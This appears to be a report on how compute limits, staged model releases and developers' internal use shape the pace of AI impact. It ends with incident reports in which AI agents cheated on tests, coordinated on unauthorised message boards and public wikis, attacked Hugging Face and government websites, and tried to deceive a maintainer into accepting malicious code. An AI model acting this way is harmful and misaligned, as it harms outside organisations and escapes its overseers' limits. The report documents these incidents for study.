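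Both companies had an interest in being believed. Anthropic did have less computing power than OpenAI. Epoch cites an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and OpenAI's at 1.9. The peak-hour quotas also suggest that Anthropic had little computing power to spare. But a company short of chips can still sell a model to everyone at a high price or with low quotas, so the shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic excluded most customers.

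Later events fit either explanation, and both reasons may have played a part. By June, Anthropic had secured more chips and released a version of the more capable Mythos 5 to the public with extra safeguards. The reason for a restriction matters because one that exists only for lack of chips will end when the chips arrive, whether or not the model is safe to release.

### Whether scarcity prevents harm

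A shortage of computing power can slow a model's average effect on the economy, but serious harm may need very little computing power. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At 35 tokens a second each, 700 agents produce 24,500 tokens a second. That is about 0.005% of Epoch's lowest capacity estimate, or two or three of its roughly 48,000 racks. Even if the agents' model used 100 times as much computing power per token as Kimi K2.6, they would use about 0.5% of that capacity.

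Running 700 agents is also affordable. They would write about 2.1 billion tokens a day, which would cost around $8,500 at Kimi K2.6's May 2026 output price and $64,000 at GPT-5.5's. Input tokens would add to the bill, but a government or a successful criminal group could still pay it. Agents that misbehave inside a developer's own systems don't have to pay for tokens.

Some large-scale misuse also takes little compute. Writing to a million people at once, at 35 tokens a second each, would take less than 0.2% of the capacity for short exchanges. In practice it would take much less, because people spend most of a conversation reading and typing.

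When computing power is scarce, it tends to go to whoever will pay the most, and some harmful uses are very profitable. A fraudster who expects $100 from each victim can outbid a school that would save $2 of a teacher's time. The shortage may also hurt defenders more than attackers, because an attacker may need to find only one flaw, while a company defending itself has to check all its software.

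The limit on total use is also flexible. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. With the main AI laboratories at Google and Meta included, the share was probably still below half. The rest served other purposes, such as choosing advertisements, generating images and running smaller companies' models. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could rent all of the world's AI computing power, they would have three to five times as much as they used then.

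They couldn't do this immediately, because other companies own or have already rented those chips, but the Colossus 1 deal shows that a whole data centre can change users. A developer can move its own chips between tasks more quickly. If OpenAI still uses 44% of its computing power to run models, it could more than double the amount available to users by pausing everything else, without buying more chips. It would have the strongest reason to do so just after a capability jump, when customers would pay most for the new model.

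The largest AI developers may later have less room to expand by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. In a simple projection by Epoch, the two largest start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would use about 80% of it. After that, they could hardly expand faster than the industry makes chips, so a shortage could delay the broad economic effects of a new model for longer than it does now, although a few hundred agents would still need only a few racks of servers.

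## Restricted and staged release of new models

A developer with enough chips to serve everyone can still choose to serve only a few users. This friction is deliberate, and because the developer announces its decisions, researchers can count the days of delay. The choice also determines who uses a new ability first, which matters most for harm that a few users can cause.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to attack. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to repair important software first.

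Eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received access at the launch, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could scan their own code and open-source programs, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks, so their head start was longer than it appears from the public dates.

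In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that wider access had depended on whether Anthropic could build good enough safeguards, and that the company now considered Fable 5 safe to release. The less restricted Mythos 5 remained available only to vetted partners, and Anthropic had no clear timeline for widening access.

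### The release record

| Model | First public date in 2026 | Who had access | Stated reason for the limit | Wait for wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | 63 days, until Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | The public, except from 12 June to 1 July | US government's security concerns | 19 days of suspension |
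| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August (warning) | Selected organisations from 3 September, paying users soon after | Hacking ability | 27 days to the first release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September (press report) | No public release | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | 50 days, until GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Paying users and developers | Higher-risk cyber help needs vetting | None for the general version |
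| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | Fable for the public, Mythos for vetted organisations | Possible misuse in cyberattacks and biology | None for Fable, no date for Mythos |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

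Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026), or after 18 days or two weeks according to other reports. The order delayed use but didn't make it more gradual, because Fable 5's customers all lost access at the same time and later regained it at the same time.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more deliberately. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, days after delaying Astra because of its hacking ability. The defenders had GPT-5.6-Cyber for 24 days before Astra's first release, but it was probably much weaker than the model they were preparing for. OpenAI reports that, on a test built from software flaws of the previous three months, Astra ran its own code on the target in 39.0% of cases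 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.5%, both without production safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers would get the model's most powerful cyber functions.

The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, never reached the public. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that after internal safety tests OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October. The problem was the model's conduct, so vetting customers would not have solved it. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the successor reached subscribers and developers on the same day, 17 November. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship than they would have under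 the October plan.

The wait for a general version therefore fell from 63 days to 27 to none. Restrictions may be loosening, but three cases from two companies are weak evidence, and each wait is measured from a different event. The waits could also have shortened because the developers already had filters from the previous model and needed less time to build new ones.

### Filtering a model instead of withholding it

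Restrictions on the most dangerous functions have lasted much longer. On 1 December, 238 days after the Glasswing announcement, ordinary customers still could not buy a Mythos model, although the group of permitted users had grown. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer filters blocking cyber work.

Anthropic has also changed what it withholds. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with safeguards that limit Fable in risky areas. A shortage of chips therefore can't explain why Mythos 5.2 is restricted, because the public already uses the same model. The safeguards make little difference to most users. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%.

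At the start of September, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. Later that month, it released Opus 5.5 for general use. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of simulated cyberattacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. So within weeks, the public had a model with more hacking ability than the restricted one, and only the safeguards kept people from using that ability.

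Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have shown what AI models can do without those safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that experts had spent five months building the network, and that GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 to break in. However, nobody was defending the network during the test, and a technical error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

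AISI published this on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on general sale. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests.

Filters fail differently from access restrictions, because people can jailbreak a model only if they can reach it. Once millions of people can reach it, one reliable bypass could release the restricted functions within hours to everyone who learns of it. Filtering delays the impact only for as long as the filters work, and does not make it more gradual if they stop working.

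### How long one developer can hold an ability back

A developer can't restrict the release of its competitors' models. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Anthropic's nearest competitor was therefore at most weeks behind.

Cryptography is a second example. In a joint statement in December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A third company could probably find similar weaknesses, since these two did so within months of each other.

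Open-weight models set a later but firmer limit on restricted release, because their developers cannot withdraw them and anyone can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 they generally lag the best closed models by about four months. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models with closed models released earlier. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from February, a lag of four months. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

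Barry, writing for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reaches a similar figure with the newer GLM-5.3. The number depends on the test. AISI considers its long simulated attacks weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them.

With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. The same lag puts an equivalent of GPT-6 Astra in the first months of 2027, and Fakti.bg reports that AISI also thinks comparable open-weight abilities may appear that year. These dates are rough. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the April jumps, which were larger than those it had measured before.

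When such a model arrives, little will slow its users down. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the comparison, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 to run on V4-Pro and $46 on GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 on the closed models, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

### What a head start is worth

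OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* argues for staged release so that trusted defenders have the best models before attackers use AI on a large scale. AISI likewise regards the lag before open-weight models catch up as time to prepare. The argument for giving defenders access first is sound, because the same scan can guide an attack or a repair, and whoever runs it first has the advantage.

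A restricted release may end before defenders have finished repairing their software. In its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic wrote that defending the world's software "might take years" while AI abilities would probably advance substantially within months. On those estimates, a head start of four to seven months is enough for only part of the work. Six months was too short for many owners to patch their machines against the Slammer worm.

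The extra time before wider release is most useful where one organisation can protect many others. A browser maker can send a fix to all its users automatically, which is a good reason to give Apple, Google and Microsoft early access. The time is much less useful to a hospital that has to install each fix itself. Fixes can even increase the risk to organisations that are slow to install them, because they draw attention to the flaw. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. The better test of restricted release is what Glasswing's partners found and how much of it they fixed.

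Restriction also hinders defenders. According to Axios, many have met high refusal rates from leading models, because a request to test a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a bank's security team or a thief. Vetting separates the two, but it takes time, and a small charity's only IT worker may never apply for it.

In the cryptography case, the companies restricted the findings as well as the models. They told the US government, withheld their methods and began moving their own systems to newer cryptography without the weaknesses. They had planned to finish the move in several years but now aim for the first half of 2027. Warning can evidently speed up a repair, at least for two rich companies that know exactly what the danger is.

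### Who gets access

The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) criticizes restricted access: "Everybody now has a model you're not allowed to use." The launch partners in Project Glasswing included several of the world's largest companies, which could repair their products months before small competitors saw the model. Anthropic partly offset this advantage by giving $4 million to open-source security groups and model access to open-source maintainers. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work, but in October Anthropic was still running the vetting itself.

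Governments have also gained influence over releases. After the June suspension, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the US government's approval. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol as an Advanced AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited that model to trusted partners at first, after talks with the US government. A power company outside the US may therefore depend on US officials for access to tools for defending itself against cyberattacks.

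Faster erosion makes concentration less of a worry. If open-weight developers catch up within seven months, no company can monopolise a particular ability for long. But the group with early access can stay a generation ahead for as long as new models keep arriving. Releasing everything to everyone at once would avoid this, but it would give attackers the same access on the same day. For hacking, a short period of unequal access seems the smaller risk. The case for restricting release is weaker for abilities that mainly bring commercial advantage.

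### Competition and the pledge to pause

A developer gives up less by restricting a release than by halting development, because it can keep improving the model and using it internally. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that its new policy no longer commits it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, since a pause by one of several evenly matched developers would do little to keep an ability out of the world. But it removes the commitment in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

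In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down together. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating the pace across the industry, then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced it will allow embedded evaluators in some form, and that Amodei has published a second essay on what legislation should contain.

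Amodei qualifies his own proposal in a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, or projects there will pull ahead. Qian objects that nobody can say how large a lead would be enough. When she asked in Washington, the implicit answer was always "the larger, the better". She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit on speed, even though Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year.

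As a rough calculation, suppose the lead is six months and competitors keep their present pace. The leaders could stop completely for six months, or work at three quarters of their normal speed for two years, before the others caught up. Either choice would use up the whole lead. The lead might last somewhat longer if competitors progress partly by training their models on the leaders' output, because a slower or more restricted leader would give them less to copy.

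## AI companies as the first users of their own models

A developer can use a new model internally while withholding it from the public. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they were producing with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not yet announced. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that the true gain was somewhat lower. If even part of the reported gain was real, the model was already speeding up work on its successors.

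### Why internal use meets less friction

As the AI Futures Project argues, AI companies are lightly regulated and know their own models well, so they avoid most of the friction that delays other users. They also skip the sales process. Their agents already have access to the company's code and experiments, so the company can probably switch to a better model without setting up new access. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. AI research also needs little physical work apart from building data centres.

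A developer also decides who gets to use its chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges businesses that build on its models. One researcher in ten was using more than $7,000 a day. Over a year of 250 working days, an outside firm would pay at least $150,000 to match the median researcher and at least $1.75 million to match one in the top tenth. OpenAI pays only to run the chips, though it also gives up any sales it could have made with that capacity. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to models and large inference budgets could widen the leading companies' advantage over time.

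Adoption still takes time inside these companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* reports that use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from roughly 40% of employees in August 2025 to nearly 98% in 2026. OpenAI found that between November 2025 and June 2026 median use grew 56-fold in research but 13-fold in the legal department. Lawyers, finance staff and recruiters switched most of their AI use to Codex only around April 2026, though they then switched much faster than other departments had. Researchers, whose use matters most for the next model, were among the early adopters.

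Governments can add friction inside a company too, as the US export order in June did for Anthropic's foreign staff.

### What the companies report

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May | Lines merged into production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |
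| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August | Work in which Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| OpenAI's agent time for each day of human research work | Under one workday before June 2026 | 3.1 workdays in mid-August | Agents' total running time, in eight-hour days |

These figures are all self-reported, and none of them directly measures how much sooner the next model will arrive. If Claude wrote every line of code but researchers still spent most of the week deciding what to try, progress might be only slightly faster. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 workdays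 measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Anthropic's 26% is based on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level below "leads", AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at these two levels, and none was fully autonomous. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider scenarios with long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic is about halfway to that threshold if only work that Claude leads counts, but far beyond it if collaboration counts too.

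The ratings are also hard to verify. Anthropic based them on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk.

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. That is a large difference, because the intern still needs people to come up with its tasks.

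The clearest sign of a jump in internal use is OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this use, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. The median researcher's daily use stayed around $150 to $165 into July, then rose to about $600 in August. Willison guesses that the rise began when employees gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a new model roughly quadrupled internal use within weeks, before its release in September. But a higher price per token could explain part of the rise, and the figures don't measure what the researchers achieved with the agents.

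*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on how AI companies use their own models as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, because benchmarks may not reflect how much work companies have automated. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to embed could also check its claims. They are to have access comparable to that of employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

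### What still needs people and computing power

Agents do best when someone else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude has to speed up the code used to train a small AI model while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code is, so these figures do not represent speedups in training real models.

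A second experiment gave agents more freedom. They had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

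Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models to suggest a better next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. The selection favoured the models because it included only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly. On another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

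At OpenAI, agents' success rates have generally risen, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene at least once. Very little of the agents' output is high-level planning. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, much as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Anthropic's staff also now have far more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue.

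Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. On this view, researchers can greatly speed up development even if they still make all the important decisions, because each of them can direct much more work. This is plausible for routine improvements, but less convincing if researchers' productivity depends on choosing the right experiments, as the agents' failed research papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study suggest.

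Experiments also need chips. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, not to serving users or to the final training of released models. If agents propose ten times as many experiments, a company with the same number of chips has to run smaller ones or leave most of the proposals untested. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but it also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may not account for most of the increase.

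### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI could help to build better AI, which would help more with the next round. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition, in simplified notation, is

r × e × c > 1

where r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% growth in research effort, e is the percentage by which research effort grows when AI capability rises by 1%, and c is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Research effort combines people, AI researchers and experiments.

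Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop between better models and faster research to sustain an acceleration by itself. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, about 60% of that threshold. At that strength, a 10% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, adding up to roughly 25% before the effect faded. The loop would still amplify progress from other sources.

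Both numbers are uncertain. The 9% rests on reported gains among engineers, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true figure may be lower, though it has been rising. METR (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, calls the calibration a very loose first draft in a note on the paper. METR also finds the evidence for each possible bottleneck less than overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

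The loop could also produce a short spurt of progress. If AI can improve only one of two equally costly training processes, Amdahl's law limits the total saving to half, and further progress depends on the other process. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, kernels that run a model's calculations at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Such a spurt might look like any other capability jump to people outside the company, because they would see the better model but not know that the source of its improvement had run out.

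### Limits on millions of AI researchers

Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics and a co-author of Cunningham's paper, questions how useful a vast number of AI researchers would be. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two factories can make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that discover the same thing add little more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Progress therefore depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for coordinating them.

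If current tools could coordinate only 10,000 researchers, for example, adding another 990,000 would achieve almost nothing until the tools improved. A company with more chips can run many experiments side by side, but it still has to wait when one experiment depends on the result of another. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a small but varied human team.

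Trammell describes three possible outcomes, depending on how fast coordination technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing supply of AI researchers, coordination does not hold them back. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology they are working on, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which outcome is most likely. Trammell suggests giving growing groups of agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, to see at what size additional agents mostly duplicate work. He also expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training.

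*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) highlights how long each round of AI improving AI research takes. AI capabilities can't grow towards infinity within a finite time unless that interval rapidly shrinks to zero. Progress can still be fast if the interval stays fixed. If each round took four months and doubled the productivity of AI research, productivity would rise eightfold in a year.

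### How internal use affects smoothing

If a developer's own use of its models drives the next capability jump, slow adoption elsewhere does little to delay that jump. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and uses each one internally for two months before release. The new model can then help with half the work on its successor before any customer starts using it. A hospital's four-year approval process would delay the effects on its patients without delaying the next model.

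Customers can still influence the pace through money. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include a loop in which more capable AI raises revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Slow adoption would weaken that loop, though investors can pay for chips long before customers do. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people often overstate how far AI companies can get around friction by deploying their models internally, because the companies have strong incentives to see their systems adopted across the economy, and developing models faster does not remove the obstacles to adoption.

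Deployment friction is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will change as fast as an AI laboratory. But a shortage of chips or good ideas inside the laboratory makes the next capability jump smaller or later without making its effects more gradual.

Developers can add friction to their own research, but they can easily move computing power to other models. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking ability. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. The restriction slowed work on the most dangerous model but freed chips for research on others.

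Finally, AI might accelerate only in a narrow range of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which models become much better at AI research but not much better at most economically valuable work. Such progress would probably extend to other tasks with easily checked results, such as mathematics and programming. The economy might then change slowly even without deployment friction. But computers can often check the results of hacking too, so the same models could quickly get better at it. A developer's own agents would then have that ability before any outside defender could prepare for it.

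## Incident reports: software agents that reached outside systems

Between April and October 2026, agents run by AI developers and their testers repeatedly entered, or tried to enter, other organisations' computer systems. In most cases, the models behind these agents were either unavailable to the public or available only with safeguards, which the testers had switched off. The incident reports are the most direct evidence of how soon software-only agents can affect the outside world, and they give some idea of how long people take to notice.

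### An espionage campaign with a released model

People directed the agent in the first widely reported case, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers used Claude Code, which anyone could buy. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that they targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and that Claude Code did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that they breached only a small number of their targets.

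The attackers avoided most of the frictions that slow an ordinary firm, since they didn't need a regulator's approval or have to reorganise anyone's work. Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop them at first, but the company later noticed the activity and ended it. Most of the targets' own defences apparently held. Anthropic's 80–90% figure measures how much of the work the agent did, so it doesn't show how much more the attackers achieved by using AI.

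### Agents taking hacking tests

In the 2026 cases, nobody had told the agents to attack the organisations they reached. The largest case began with a very difficult hacking test at OpenAI. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the company was running tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

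Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and report the group figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) explains that within four hours the agents had worked out a general way to cheat on the test, and that the attack grew out of their attempts to get the cheating accepted. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

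Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. The instructions for the exercise said there was no internet access and set no limits on what the model could enter. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Anthropic says the model therefore treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

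Google had a similar case in May, when a Gemini model got into three companies' websites during a test by the security firm Irregular. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google calls this "mistaken identity" and says the model stopped each time. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an evaluation in which the firm's engineers invented a name for the target company without realising it matched a real web domain. In most runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it tried to get into the real domain.

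AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the clearest figures on how often agents reached outside systems in a single test. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

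Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use at the time, took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). It was already on sale, but AISI had switched off its filters against hacking. These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

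### Agents doing ordinary research

Other agents tried to get into outside systems when they were only supposed to look up information. On 18 June, an agent that OpenAI was training to do medical research online reached non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* (2026) reports that the portal held no individual medical records and that, according to the government, the agent did not compromise the main Medicare systems.

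From 24 May to 22 June, thousands of agents used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. They were supposed to have only controlled web access but discovered that they could edit public wikis, according to Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. Within hours of the first news report in September, volunteers were finding more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

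Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, searched the public records of a web security service for further traces of the agents. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts in May and June to hack public data providers, including an Australian government health institute. Each began as an ordinary search for data and became a hacking attempt after normal requests failed. None appears to have succeeded. The researchers link two of the attempts to the agents that had used the wiki, and trace similar but milder activity back to 6 March.

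A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, reported two more failed attempts, one on the US Department of Education and one on Canada's national archive. According to TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026), agents looking for school statistics sent the Department of Education's site more than 200,000 requests on 17 June. Transluce could not confidently attribute all of this activity to OpenAI. Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used several US government sites in unexpected ways but says it found no sign that they reached non-public information.

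### A released model with its safeguards on

The latest well-documented case is harder to blame on missing safeguards. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs was testing how agents respond to an impossible task. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the agents had to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and their instructions repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's website.

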